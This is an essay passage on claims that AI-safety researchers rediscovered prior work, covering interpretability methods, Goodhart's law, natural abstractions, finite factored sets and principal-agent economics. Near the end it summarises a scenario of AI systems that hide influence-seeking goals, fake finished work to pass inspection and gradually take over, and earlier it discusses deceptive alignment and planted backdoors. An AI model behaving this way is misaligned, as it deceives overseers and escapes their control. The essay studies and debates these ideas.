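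In 2022 a team at Anthropic, the AI company that Olah had joined, published *Toy Models of Superposition*, which adds an account of when superposition occurs. The team trained tiny networks and found that they store more features than they have dimensions when the features are sparse, and tend to arrange them in regular shapes, including triangles like the one above. Casper considered the paper's discussion of related work much more thorough than those in the earlier articles.

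*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) cites an anonymous social media critic whose complaint was better aimed than Casper's. The critic thought Anthropic was wrong not to ground its work in compressed sensing, which recovers sparse signals from fewer measurements than are normally needed, or in the theory of frames, which are sets of vectors with more members than they need to span a space. Three directions 120 degrees apart are a standard example of a frame, which mathematicians call the Mercedes-Benz frame.

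Casper had more trouble showing what harm the separate vocabularies had done. His main example was Anthropic's 2022 work on the softmax linear unit, a component that lets strongly active neurons suppress others in the same layer, which makes each neuron easier to interpret. Disentanglement researchers had already used this technique, called lateral inhibition, and the image classifier AlexNet had a version of it in 2012. Casper thought Anthropic's paper made the technique seem newer than it was.

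Filan objected that the paper names lateral inhibition as one thing that could help, so the researchers hardly seemed to have reinvented it. Casper agreed that they probably knew the history, but he worried that readers in the safety community would hear a lot about this one technique and little about the alternatives. When Filan asked which outside work deserved more attention, Casper said he didn't have a very good answer, and suggested research on automatically generating inputs that reveal a network's flaws.

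### Contrast-consistent search as a probe

His second example is *contrast-consistent search*, a 2022 method by Collin Burns and colleagues for finding out whether a language model represents a statement as true, whatever it outputs. The researcher writes out a yes-or-no question twice, once answered "yes" and once answered "no", and records the model's internal activity as it processes each version. The researcher then adjusts the two sets of recordings to remove differences that come only from the words "yes" and "no". A small classifier turns each adjusted recording into a number between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the statement is true.

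Nobody tells the classifier which answers are correct. Its training minimises this quantity, averaged over many questions:

(p(yes) + p(no) − 1)² + (the smaller of p(yes) and p(no))²

The first term penalises scores that don't add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second penalises hedging, since a classifier could otherwise score everything 0.5. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give a total penalty of 0.01, two scores of 0.5 give 0.25, and the contradictory scores 0.9 and 0.8 give 1.13.

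Casper thought the approach promising and called his objections nitpicks. He would have called the method contrastive probing. A *probe* is a small classifier trained on a network's internal activity, and researchers had published work using probes on language models since about 2016. The paper used the word "probe" but didn't discuss the probing literature, and Casper pointed to an earlier example of probing without supervision. He also thought "self-supervised" more accurate than "unsupervised", because the method needs pairs of true and false statements. Sharkey and colleagues also treat the method as a probe that still needs positive and negative cases.

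Casper didn't cite anyone who had trained a probe on this penalty before, so Burns and colleagues may well have been first, and the case concerns naming and missing citations. The neglected literature could still have helped. Saphra and Wiegreffe recount that critics of early probes complained of missing baselines, and that some probes seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. Those critics were asking what, besides the property you want, could produce a good score.

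The formula used in contrast-consistent search has no term for truth. Any property that belongs to exactly one statement in each pair will satisfy it, as Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved in late 2023. They also found in experiments that such methods tend to pick up whatever feature is most prominent in the network's activity.

### Explaining a network as writing a program

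Casper's boldest case concerns *mechanistic interpretability*, which aims to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. He divided the work into two steps: forming a hypothesis about what the network computes, and testing it. He considered testing tractable but thought forming hypotheses about anything complicated would be very hard, because it amounts to writing a program.

Computer scientists have names for several versions of that task. Program synthesis is writing a program from a description of what it should do, program induction is working it out from examples of inputs and outputs, and translation is converting it from one formal language to another. Casper argued that researchers who study a network's weights and activity are translating from a language much less readable than Python or Java. All three fields have long histories of failing to scale. He thought safety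 researchers had avoided this difficulty by choosing toy tasks, such as modular addition, for which a person could easily write the program.

Casper said he had never seen anyone in the safety community point out the connection. One commenter replied that it was possible but far from obvious that mechanistic interpretability requires program synthesis, and that "reinventing" was much too strong a word. Another wondered why Casper hadn't mentioned that these researchers had compared their work to reconstructing a program's source code from the compiled version. Olah and Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in the field, had both written about the comparison, and Nanda had consulted an expert. Casper answered that they had drawn an analogy without taking any methods from it. A later reader pointed out that one could describe any scientific explanation, including the equations for the motion of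 the stars, as a program.

The last objection is the most serious, because a comparison that fits all of science can't show that one group has neglected a particular field. Filan raised a more technical objection. Researchers studying a trained network have the task description, the inputs and outputs, and every weight, so their problem might be easier than any of the three related ones. Casper agreed that this helps in practice but knew of no proof that it removes the difficulty. Filan also described a theoretical result that points the other way, in which someone can hide a backdoor in a two-layer network so that finding it, even with full access to the weights, is as hard as solving a difficult graph problem.

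Safety researchers hadn't claimed any result that program synthesis researchers already had, so none of this is rediscovery. The older fields could instead offer a warning about scale, though some of Casper's evidence for it is now out of date. He cited a 2020 study in which language models had limited success at translating code, and they have since become far better at it. Casper himself told Filan that better generative and coding models now made it possible to automate parts of interpretability.

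### Causal scrubbing and causal abstraction

In December 2022, researchers at Redwood Research published *causal scrubbing*, a method for Casper's second step, on the Alignment Forum. Casper called it exciting but warned that it can only be as good as the hypotheses researchers test with it. In the comments on his post, a reader who worked on other parts of alignment suggested that the method might be another rediscovery. The reader pointed to a series of papers on *causal abstraction* by Atticus Geiger, Thomas Icard and Christopher Potts, but admitted to not having looked closely.

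A member of the causal scrubbing team replied that they had known Geiger's work well before writing the post and thought it importantly different, but had forgotten to cite it. He hoped to fix this in a forthcoming paper. The reader was glad to hear it, and the exchange ended there. Later papers usually cite the forum post.

Both methods test a claim about what part of a network does. For example, the claim might be that a network that adds three numbers first computes the sum of the first two and stores it in a certain group of neurons.

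Geiger and colleagues test for causal abstraction with *interchange interventions*. For example, a researcher might hypothesize that certain neurons in a network that adds three numbers store the sum of the first two. The researcher runs the network on 1 + 2 + 3 and on 4 + 5 + 6, then copies those neurons' activity from the second run into the first. If the hypothesis is right, the network should now answer 9 + 3 = 12. If it still answers 6, the hypothesis is wrong. The researcher repeats this for many pairs of inputs and counts how often the network's answer matches the prediction.

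In causal scrubbing, Redwood's researchers replace a network's activity on one input with its activity on another, choosing swaps that should not change the answer if their hypothesis is right. If the neurons store only the sum of the first two numbers, their activity on 2 + 1 + 7 should work in place of their activity on 1 + 2 + 3, because both sums are 3, and the network should still answer 6. The researchers also replace activity that should be irrelevant under the hypothesis with activity from random inputs. They then measure how much of the network's original performance remains. A large drop means that the hypothesis is missing something the network uses.

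Both tests copy activity from one run into another and check whether the output fits a simpler causal model. Sharkey and colleagues describe causal scrubbing as a generalised form of path patching, in which the researcher replaces activity only along chosen connections, and consider it close to interchange interventions. Geiger and colleagues have since presented causal abstraction as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability, and list causal scrubbing among the methods it can express. This evidence supports both the reader's claim that the two tests are closely related and the Redwood author's claim that they aren't the same.

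Still, because of the missing citation, anyone who read only the Redwood post would have learned a way of testing hypotheses but missed two years of papers on when a simple causal model counts as a faithful summary of a complicated one.

Casper also questioned the novelty of how some researchers used such tests to generate hypotheses, stripping away parts of a network until only those needed for a task remained. He compared this to network compression, an established field, and cited a 2020 result by Vivek Ramanujan and colleagues, who showed that researchers can "train" a network with random weights just by deleting the weights that hurt its performance. A fragment that performs a task on its own therefore needn't be what the full network uses to perform it. When a commenter asked why the pruned network shouldn't generalise, Casper conceded that it might, and said his point was about fragments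 taken out of context.

### Where the criticised work appeared

The rigor objection is about forum writing, but Casper directed his charge at a community, and most of the works he criticised were not forum posts.

| Work | Where it appeared | Complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Olah and colleagues on visualising features, 2017 | *Distill*, a reviewed online journal | No discussion of entanglement |
| Olah and colleagues on circuits, 2020 | *Distill* | Passing mention of entanglement, without a citation |
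| Softmax linear units, 2022 | Anthropic's own website | Little on earlier uses of lateral inhibition |
| Contrast-consistent search, 2022 | Preprint, then the ICLR machine-learning conference | Name and missing literature on probes |
| Causal scrubbing, 2022 | Alignment Forum | Missing citation of causal abstraction |

Strictly speaking, only causal scrubbing is forum writing, and a commenter, not Casper, made the complaint about it. ICLR reviewers accepted the paper on contrast-consistent search with the gaps that Casper noticed.

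*Distill* is a less clear case. Olah co-founded it and was one of its editors, so it was less independent of him than most journals would have been. The 2020 article also opened a looser series of invited pieces that Saphra and Wiegreffe call blog posts. Even so, reviewers evidently also let through work that neglects earlier literature, so publication on a forum is weaker evidence that nobody checked the prior art.

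Casper picked prominent works, which are the most likely to reach journals and conferences. Ordinary forum posts on interpretability may cite less, but we can't tell from his examples. The forums could also have contributed by giving safety researchers a place to talk mostly to each other, wherever they published their papers.

### What commenters objected to

Several readers welcomed Casper's post. The reader who brought up causal abstraction saw the same pattern in research on learning human values from behaviour. A newcomer to interpretability, who had spent the previous week skimming the academic literature, found the citations well timed. The newcomer also complained that forum writers neglected recent work on causality, and this complaint led to the argument about finite factored sets.

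Others thought Casper hadn't shown any harm. One commenter argued that groups often study the same idea under different names, and that both can benefit from their slightly different perspectives. He also noted that academics joke about the colleague who always complains that you haven't cited his favourite work, and that almost any paper looks less original in hindsight. He doubted that Casper could find an older paper on entanglement with the same arguments and similar experiments.

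Casper, who posts as scasper, replied that he objected not only to the citations in Olah's articles but also to the confusion and redundant work caused by the line of research they had started. The difference in terminology had confused him too, and he thought that disentanglement researchers had produced useful methods for building networks that are easier to interpret, while the safety community had not.

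The commenter then distinguished between a field whose groups each have their own vocabulary, which is normal, and a group that develops its own vocabulary because it is isolated, and wastes effort as a result. Casper's evidence fitted both situations, so the commenter asked for a case where someone had claimed a result as new that already existed in a named paper, or a real example of confusion that better contact would have prevented. This was a fair request. Casper's own confusion is one such example, but Arora and colleagues' paper would have been a stronger answer than anything in the disentanglement literature.

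Another reader strongly downvoted the post, arguing that reframing and even rediscovery have value. Casper replied that he did not object to productive reframing but saw nothing productive in these cases. He added that the work on polysemanticity and superposition had caused harmful "generational confusion and insularity".

The post also equated *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves well in training while hiding different goals, with *trojans*, which are triggers for bad behaviour that an attacker plants in a model. Another reader saw similarities but objected that whether a model is deceptive depends on its reasoning, and that deception needn't show up as a sharp change in behaviour when a trigger appears. Casper told Filan that he was deliberately using a broader definition, on which a model is deceptive if it has faults that ordinary testing won't reveal. This definition makes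 the equivalence plausible, largely because it leaves out the reasoning that the reader cared about.

### Two communities and a joint paper

In 2024 Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe traced the history behind the accusation. In their account, mechanistic interpretability began in computer vision, where researchers usually explained a network by highlighting the pixels that most affected its answer, and studying circuits was new. But from 2021 its practitioners moved to language models, whose internals researchers in natural language processing had been studying since 2016. Those researchers had their own workshop, BlackboxNLP, by 2018.

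Saphra and Wiegreffe list many parallels between the two groups, including work on single neurons, probes and attention (the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier words in a text). Several researchers from the older group had complained publicly in 2023 and 2024 that the newcomers were reinventing or rediscovering earlier work. The newcomers' popular tutorials helped to hide this history, since they often begin their account of the literature in 2021 or 2022.

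The clearest factual error that Saphra and Wiegreffe document is about activation patching, which copies activity from one run of a network into another. Nanda's guide to the field credited the technique to a 2022 paper, but they write that Jesse Vig and colleagues had applied it to neural networks in 2020, as had Geiger and colleagues. A student relying on the guide would have dated the technique two years late and missed the people developing its theory.

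Their explanation for the split does involve forums. They write that until mid-2023 researchers shared most mechanistic interpretability work on blogs and forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, in chat groups or at invitation-only workshops. Some argued against academic publication because they feared it would speed up dangerous AI. The newcomers may have assumed that the older group stayed off the forums for lack of interest, when many of its members didn't know that the discussion existed. Nanda conceded that even after mechanistic researchers began submitting to general machine-learning conferences, they rarely submitted to the specialised venues for language-model interpretability. A rule against circulating preprints, since dropped, had put some of them off.

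Saphra and Wiegreffe aren't neutral, since both come from the older group. They presented the paper at BlackboxNLP, a reviewed but sympathetic venue. Yonatan Belinkov, who founded the workshop and co-edited its proceedings, is among the critics they quote. Much of their evidence of rediscovery consists of social media posts, and similar aims and methods don't always mean identical results. They do credit the newcomers with real advances, including the discovery of *induction heads*, components that work in pairs to find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict whatever followed it. Previous work had mostly described such components one at a time.

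They say the two groups were already merging, partly because students and funders were drawn to the word "mechanistic". The word can now mean the study of causal mechanisms, any look inside a model, the work of the safety-minded community or the whole field. Geiger's lecture slides, *The Emerging Causal Paradigm in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use these four definitions. The slides present causal abstraction, the theory that Redwood's researchers forgot to cite, as part of mechanistic interpretability, the label also applied to Redwood's method.

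Casper, Geiger and Nanda then joined Sharkey and others, including contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities, in writing *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. The paper came out in January 2025 and kept the word "superposition". After open review, it appeared in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* that September.

Interpretability researchers share a vocabulary but still lack shared standards. *The quest for the right mediator*, a survey by Mueller, Brinkmann, Belinkov and colleagues in the journal *Computational Linguistics*, found "little unity in the field". It reports that most studies still use improvised evaluations and share no theoretical foundations, which makes it hard to measure progress or compare methods.

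## Results already known in statistics and economics

Casper's cases mostly concerned experiments and methods, where two groups can do similar work without finding the same thing. Mathematical posts are easier to judge because you can compare the new result directly with the old one. Four well-known pieces of forum theory closely resemble work in statistics or economics. They are Garrabrant's account of how measures fail, John Wentworth's theory of natural abstractions, Garrabrant's finite factored sets, and Paul Christiano's story of how AI systems might gradually take over.

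### Goodhart's law and the optimizer's curse

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once officials use it for control. Alignment researchers have a similar worry, because developers train AI systems on a measurable stand-in, or *proxy*, for what they really want. In Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), a forum post, he separated four ways in which a proxy can fail, with basketball as his example:

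- *Causal*: the proxy goes along with the goal but doesn't produce it. Someone who wants to be taller takes up basketball.
- *Extremal*: the relationship fails at extreme values. The tallest man on record, at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk.
- *Adversarial*: other people game the proxy. Players lie about their height.
- *Regressional*: the proxy is the goal plus some noise, so choosing the highest score also selects for lucky noise.

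Only the last of these has obvious prior art. Suppose each job candidate has a true value V, and an interviewer sees only a score U = V + noise. V and the noise are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Half the variance in scores then comes from value, so a candidate's expected value is half their score. Someone who scores 3 is worth 1.5 on average.

Now the interviewer sees 100 candidates and hires the one with the highest score. The best of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.5. The standard deviation of the scores is √2 times larger, so on average the winner scores about 3.5 and is worth about 1.8. An interviewer who could see true value would have hired someone worth about 2.5 on average.

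Francis Galton described the underlying effect, regression to the mean, in the 1880s, after noticing that the children of very tall parents tend to be shorter than their parents. In a 2006 paper in *Management Science*, James Smith and Robert Winkler analysed how the effect arises when someone chooses the best option, and named it the *optimizer's curse*. They showed that a decision maker who takes unbiased estimates at face value and picks the highest should expect the result to fall short of the estimate. They recommended Bayesian corrections, which in the hiring example means halving every score.

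Garrabrant's regressional type has the same formal object and claim as results he already knew. His post lists regression to the mean, the optimizer's curse and the winner's curse (the same effect in auctions) as examples of it. He renamed them deliberately because he wanted a single label to sit beside those of his other three types.

The older work could still have improved Garrabrant's advice. He wrote that when only the regressional effect is present, you should still choose the option with the largest proxy value. That is right for the 100 candidates, whose scores are all equally noisy. But suppose one candidate scores 3 with noise of variance 1, and another scores 4 after a sloppy interview with noise of variance 4. The first is worth 3 × 1/(1 + 1) = 1.5 on average, and the second is worth 4 × 1/(1 + 4) = 0.8. A Bayesian correction shrinks each score according to its reliability, which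 makes the first candidate the better choice. Garrabrant did mention calculating the expected value from the proxy, but as a way to get an accurate estimate rather than to choose an option.

The taxonomy became a paper a few months later. In *New paper* (2018), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he worked, Garrabrant explained that David Manheim had helped write it up. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) has only seven references, and for the regressional type it cites *Why the tails come apart*, a LessWrong post from 2014. It doesn't cite Smith and Winkler or mention regression to the mean or the optimizer's curse, though the original post gives readers the terms they need to find the statistics. Manheim and Garrabrant took more care over the history of the law, noting that the social scientist Donald Campbell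 arguably has priority over Goodhart.

Another forum author objected to the label in *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, arguing that the regressional type doesn't feel like what the original law was about, and that any definition wide enough to include it is very wide. The hiring example partly supports this. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse, under optimisation, of the statistical relationship between proxy and goal. But the rule "expect half the score" holds at every score, so in that sense the relationship doesn't collapse.

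The correlation falls from 0.71 across all candidates to about 0.31 among those selected for scoring above 3, because their scores are close together while their true values still vary widely. Psychologists who validate entrance tests have long called this restriction of range.

### Sufficient statistics and Wentworth's generalisation

Wentworth's programme on *natural abstractions* uses more mathematics. It starts from the hypothesis that many different minds, human and artificial, will learn roughly the same concepts, because very little information about an object matters far away from it. A mouse running from a cat needs to know the cat's position and direction, but not how each hair moves. If this is true, AI systems should have internal versions of many human concepts, which would make it easier to point them at human goals.

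Wentworth developed the theory over several years in a long series of posts and only sketched most of the proofs. Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) checked it most thoroughly in *Natural Abstractions*, a LessWrong review of the whole programme. They confirmed their reading with Wentworth in person and showed him a draft.

The oldest idea in the programme is the *sufficient statistic*, a summary of data that keeps all the information relevant to the question. Ronald Fisher introduced it around 1920. John D. Cook's *Sufficient statistic paradox* (2020) uses coin flips as an example. To estimate a coin's bias, you need only the number of flips and the number of heads, because the order of the results adds no information.

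The summary in this case stays two numbers long even after a million flips. In 1935 and 1936, Georges Darmois, Bernard Koopman and Edwin Pitman worked out when a summary can stay a fixed length as the data grows. *KPD is a weak obstruction*, a forum post on the theorem, notes that the three worked independently. Rediscovery therefore also happens among people who publish in journals.

The *Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem* applies to data points that come independently from one distribution with an unknown parameter θ. Under some regularity conditions, a summary of fixed size exists only if the distribution belongs to the *exponential family*, meaning that it has this form:

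P(x given θ) = h(x) × exp(f(θ) · g(x)) / Z(θ)

In an exponential family, the data point x and the parameter θ interact only through the product f(θ) · g(x), so the sum of g(x) over all the data is a sufficient statistic. For a coin with chance p of heads, let x be 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Then g(x) = x and f(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), and the sum of the x's is the number of heads. The Cauchy distribution, which often produces extreme outliers, isn't in the exponential family. A statistician estimating its centre from 1,000 measurements can't replace them with a short summary without losing information.

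Wentworth's *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois* (2021) drops the requirement that the data points be independent. Each variable need only interact directly with a few others, as in most physical systems, but some variables can be exceptions that don't follow the exponential form. If the summary has D numbers and each variable has at most k others in its immediate neighbourhood, there are fewer than k² × D exceptions. For a computer circuit made of simple logic gates, Wentworth takes k to be 6. If three numbers summarise a circuit of a million variables, fewer than 108 variables can be exceptions.

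Wentworth kept the established name of the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem and explained the original first, so nobody could accuse him of renaming it. But statisticians had been generalising the theorem for decades, and he didn't discuss their work. Jeffreys (1960), in *An extension of the Pitman–Koopman Theorem*, covered parameters and observations that take only discrete values, as coin flips do. Edward Barankin and Ashok Maitra published further generalisations in 1963, and Gayen and Kumar published another in 2022, in *Generalized Fisher-Darmois-Koopman-Pitman Theorem and Rao-Blackwell Type Estimators for Power-Law Distributions*. Chan, Lang and Jenner list no earlier proof of the version for sparse networks, so Wentworth's result looks like a new extension.

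Commenters found conditions that Wentworth had left out. One pointed out that the range of possible values must not depend on the parameter. If data are drawn uniformly between 0 and an unknown maximum θ, the largest data point is a sufficient statistic, yet the distribution isn't in the exponential family. Wentworth replied, "Good catch, thanks." Another commenter noted that a mathematician can encode any list of numbers as a single number, which seems to make the size of a summary meaningless. Wentworth answered that he had assumed smooth functions and had said so in a companion post.

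Lang later wrote a formal proof of the theorem, with only some regularity conditions left to clarify. The theorem's connection to abstractions is less well supported. Wentworth had expected most everyday abstractions to follow the exponential form, which would let software represent them compactly. That was a bold expectation, because exponential families are quite a restricted class and modern statistics uses far richer ones, as John D. Cook notes. In a 2022 update Wentworth mentioned a proof connecting his theorem to the rest of the programme. He then told the reviewers that this proof was wrong, and that he put an 80 percent chance on the statement it was meant to prove also being wrong.

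### The Telephone Theorem

Wentworth's *The Telephone Theorem* (2021) is about information that passes through many steps, as in the children's game where each player whispers a message to the next. The *data-processing inequality* is a standard result in information theory for this situation. Each step can use only the message it receives, so it can't add information about the original.

Suppose players pass a yes-or-no message down a line, and each pass reverses it 10 percent of the time. The second player has the right answer 90 percent of the time, the eleventh about 55 percent, and the twenty-first about 50.6 percent, barely better than chance. But if every player correctly repeats one feature of the message, such as its length, the last player receives that feature unchanged.

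Wentworth's argument takes four steps:

1. By the data-processing inequality, information about the original message never increases.
2. It can't fall below zero, so it must settle at some limit.
3. Near the limit, each step loses almost nothing.
4. A step loses exactly nothing only if some quantity is equal on both sides of it and carries all the surviving information.

He concluded that only such conserved quantities can carry information over long distances. For gas in a sealed box, these quantities are its energy, volume and number of molecules, which physicists already use to describe it.

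The conserved quantity can be spread over many copies. In Wentworth's example, you cut two copies of a piece of string, each with a small error, then two copies of each copy, and so on. After many rounds, you can learn little about the original length from a single string. But the average over all the strings in a round converges, and its total error never exceeds that of one copy.

Wentworth named the data-processing inequality as a step in his proof, so he can't have rediscovered it. One reader, in a self-described "uncharitable summary", thought the mathematics "pretty tautological". On this reading, the theorem says that the probabilities you'd give the first message after seeing the latest one are all you need to keep to predict the first, which is true by definition, and that those probabilities stop changing in the long run. The same reader found the proof interesting and not trivial.

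The second statement has closer prior art than the inequality. Probability textbooks contain a theorem, which some call Lévy's downward theorem, that estimates based on a shrinking stock of information converge. In the telephone game, the latest message is as good a guide to the original as the latest message together with all later ones. The information in that combined set shrinks at every step, so the convergence follows in a couple of lines. This part of the theorem can fairly be called a rediscovery. Wentworth's own contribution was to propose that minds form concepts about the information that survives the chain, which the theorem doesn't prove.

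### What the 2023 review found

Chan, Lang and Jenner found work related to Wentworth's ideas in several fields. Machine-learning researchers had asked since at least 2014 whether different neural networks learn the same features, and had found mixed evidence. Information theorists had tried to define the information that several sources share, and had proved that no definition can have all the properties they wanted. Wentworth knew that work but thought it unsuitable because it deals with small systems rather than the large ones he cared about. Philosophers had long argued about natural kinds, categories that exist in the world independently of human convention.

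One of Wentworth's definitions of an abstraction uses *resampling*, which means repeatedly picking one variable and redrawing it at random given all the others. Whatever you can still recover about the starting point must have existed in more than one place. Statisticians do nearly the same thing under the name Gibbs sampling, as Wentworth had said himself. But they want the process to lose information about its starting point quickly, while he was interested in the information it never loses. The reframing is useful because it applies an existing procedure to a new question.

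The reviewers' main criticisms were about the gap between the theorems and the hypothesis:

- **Encoding.** Information theory ignores how hard it is to read information. A securely encrypted message can hold the same information as the original and be useless to anyone without the key. Two minds could therefore have "the same" abstraction and be unable to translate between them.
- **Choice of variables.** Imagine two particles that are always on the same side of a line. If you describe them by their two positions, either one tells you the side, so the information is redundant. If you describe them by their midpoint and the distance between them, only the midpoint tells you the side, and the redundancy is gone. Physicists use both descriptions.
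- **Distance.** The Telephone Theorem is about an infinite number of steps. The speed of a spinning gear matters to someone standing next to it, but in another galaxy all trace of it has vanished.
- **Size.** The theorems don't show that the summaries are small, which is a central part of the hypothesis. Wentworth had nevertheless described a claim about low-dimensional summaries as "basically proven".

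Chan, Lang and Jenner also complained that Wentworth engaged little with existing work, ran few experiments and wrote too imprecisely. He had said in one post that he would ignore some subtleties and hope a mathematician would come along to clean them up. The reviewers gave the first full formal proofs of his two main theorems about a year and a half after he published them.

Wentworth answered in the comments. He agreed completely about encoding and distance, and said he had been working on both. He basically agreed about size, and admitted that he had been overexcited when he wrote the passage they quoted. He disputed the point about variables, arguing that physical interactions are local and so there is a strongly preferred way to divide up the universe. He also defended his informal style. He said that academic incentives push people to make their work more defensible than is good for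 finding the truth, and that there is no point in formalising a claim before you know the right form for it.

One reviewer replied that the midpoint and distances are a reasonable way to describe a group of particles, even though those quantities aren't local. The reviewer agreed that academics often add rigor for show, but thought more precision would help Wentworth reach true results faster. Wentworth then granted that the finite case was harder than he had expected. They left the question of variables open.

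A physicist in the thread described further prior art. In quantum mechanics, Wojciech Zurek and his collaborators had used redundant records, spread over many separate systems, to explain why observers agree about the world. They faced the same problem of which variables to choose, and several researchers had tried to solve it by appealing to locality, as Wentworth did. The physicist also suggested looking at the variables used to predict how fluids behave without tracking every molecule. The reviewer who answered had already rediscovered a similar idea, "like probably many others before me". None of this was in the review's survey of related work, though its three authors had searched several fields.

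Wentworth soon changed the foundation of the programme. In May 2023 he published *The Lightcone Theorem*, which covers resampling for a finite number of rounds. Influence spreads only a limited distance in each round, so parts of the system that are far enough apart end up independent given the starting state. This answered part of the objection about infinite limits.

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents who make the same predictions but explain them with different hidden variables, and ask when one agent's variables must be a function of the other's. A *natural latent* is a hidden variable that accounts for everything different parts of the data have in common, and that you can work out from any one of those parts. The bias of a coin comes close. Given the bias, two large batches of flips are independent, and you can estimate the bias well from either batch.

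In the exact version of the argument, agent A's variable accounts for everything the two batches have in common, so the batches are independent given that variable. You can read agent B's variable off either batch, so it must be independent of itself given A's. This is possible only if B's variable is constant once A's is known, which means A's variable determines B's. Information theorists have studied both conditions since the 1970s, when Peter Gács and János Körner analysed what two people can both work out, each from their own signal, and Aaron Wyner analysed what makes two signals independent. The harder part of the new work is showing that the conclusion still holds when the conditions are met only approximately. In a forum thread about one such proof, a contributor reported a partial repair after discussing it with a language model.

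The paper is more precise than the 2021 posts and states assumptions and conditions that a critic could attack. But one agent's variables can be a function of the other's without anyone being able to compute that function, so the reviewers' point about encoding still applies.

One of the 2023 review's authors later stood by its criticisms but was unsure how useful it had been, since people by then discussed natural abstractions much less. The author attributed this partly to excitement about newer topics and partly to Wentworth writing less about the subject and no longer mentoring for a training programme that brings in junior researchers. The author also thought many people might have quietly become more pessimistic about the agenda.

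### Finite factored sets and causality

LessWrong users who argued about finite factored sets eventually agreed that Garrabrant and academic researchers were asking the same question about causality. A reader would have to compare the mathematics to tell whether he duplicated their answers.

In the standard theory of causal inference, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed, a researcher starts with a list of variables and uses patterns of independence among them to rule out some diagrams of what causes what. With only two correlated variables, there are no such patterns, and either could be the cause.

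Garrabrant starts with a set of possible worlds rather than a list of variables, and treats every way of sorting the worlds into groups as a variable. A *factorisation* is a set of variables, called factors, for which choosing one value each picks out exactly one world. If a world consists of two bits, the two bits are one factorisation, and the first bit together with whether the bits differ is another. The *history* of a variable is the smallest set of factors that fixes its value, and X comes before Y if X's history is part of Y's.

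Let X, the first bit, be 1 in 30 percent of cases, and let the second bit, Y, differ from X in 20 percent of cases, whatever X is. Someone who looks only at X and Y sees a correlation but can't tell its direction. Let D record whether the bits differ. X is independent of D, but Y isn't, because the bits differ in 37 percent of cases when Y is 1 and only 10 percent when Y is 0. This suggests taking X and D as the factors. X's history then contains only X, while Y's contains both X and D, so X comes first. The inference assumes that the independence of X and D is not a coincidence, and Pearl's methods rest on a similar assumption.

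Pearl's methods would give the same answer if supplied with X, Y and D, because two independent variables that both correlate with a third suggest a common effect. Garrabrant improved on Pearl by removing the need to supply D. His work extends Pearl's theory rather than duplicating it, and he presented it that way.

In 2010 Jonas Peters, Dominik Janzing and Bernhard Schölkopf came closer with a method for finding the causal direction between two discrete variables. They try to write Y as a function of X plus noise that is independent of X, then try the reverse, and if only one attempt succeeds they take that as the direction. If you add bits so that 1 + 1 = 0, the noise in the two-bit example is D, and the method also puts X first. Their paper is therefore prior art for the smallest example but not for the general theory, because Garrabrant doesn't require the noise to be added and allows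 any way of sorting the worlds.

*Causal representation learning*, the field that critics usually compare with finite factored sets, aims to find causal variables in raw data, such as the objects in an image given as pixels. Its researchers build learning algorithms and study when those algorithms find the right variables. Garrabrant's framework defines what it means for one variable to come before another, but it is hard to use on real data. A set of four worlds has 4 factorisations, including the trivial one, a set of six has 61, and a set of eight, or three bits, has 1,681.

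In 2024 he published a preprint with Matthias Mayer and other colleagues, *Factored space models*, that restates the theory for researchers on causality. It uses pixels and objects as an example, and it generalises the standard theorem that connects Pearl's diagrams with independence in data. Causality researchers could now see what was new without first learning the forum's vocabulary.

### The economics of agency

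The complaint against Christiano was that existing literature makes his story implausible, not that he had repeated an old theorem.

In *What failure looks like* (March 2019), Christiano described a takeover without a sudden coup. People hand more and more decisions to AI systems trained on measurable goals. Some of these systems come to seek influence and behave well as long as that helps them. Eventually they run so much of the world that humans can't regain control after a crisis.

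Hanson replied on his blog in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) that Christiano's story was at odds with the literature on *principal-agent problems*, in which one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, who has different interests and often knows more. Economists measure the principal's loss partly by *agency rents*, the amount an agent earns above the minimum it would accept for the job. Hanson asked readers to imagine a rich twelve-year-old who needs someone to manage the family fortune. He thought it far from obvious that the child would do worse on average by hiring a more capable manager. Years earlier, he had made a similar objection to Yudkowsky, arguing that fears of one small AI system taking over the world in a weekend were at odds with a huge literature on economic growth.

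A simple model partly supports Hanson. Suppose effort costs an agent 10. A task succeeds 90 percent of the time with effort and 50 percent without, and the principal sees only the result and can't impose fines. To make effort worthwhile, the bonus for success must be at least 25, because 0.9 × 25 − 10 equals 0.5 × 25. On average the agent receives 22.5, of which 10 covers its effort and 12.5 is rent. If a more capable agent finds the same effort half as costly, the bonus falls to 12.5 and the rent to 6.25, so the principal gains from the agent's ability.

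But the agent might use its ability to make neglected work look finished. If work done without effort now passes inspection 80 percent of the time, the bonus has to be 100 and the rent rises to 80. So in this model, whether smarter agents are more dangerous depends on whether their intelligence makes them better at the work or better at faking it. Christiano was worried about the second possibility.

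In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong objected to an assumption behind the literature. He pointed out that human agents also betray their principals when they can get away with it, and that Hanson's argument works only if institutions or rivals stop AI systems from doing the same. He didn't think we could count on that. Another reader, who wasn't an economist, had searched for economic models with a very limited principal and a fully rational agent and found none. The reader asked Hanson for references and acknowledged that the search might have been poor.

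Christiano could accept much of Hanson's point without giving up his conclusion. His story requires AI systems to gain some influence from their work, keep it, and together come to hold a great deal of it. People could still lose control collectively even if each person who hired an AI system made a sensible bargain, much as the fish can run out even though each fisherman gains from one more trip.

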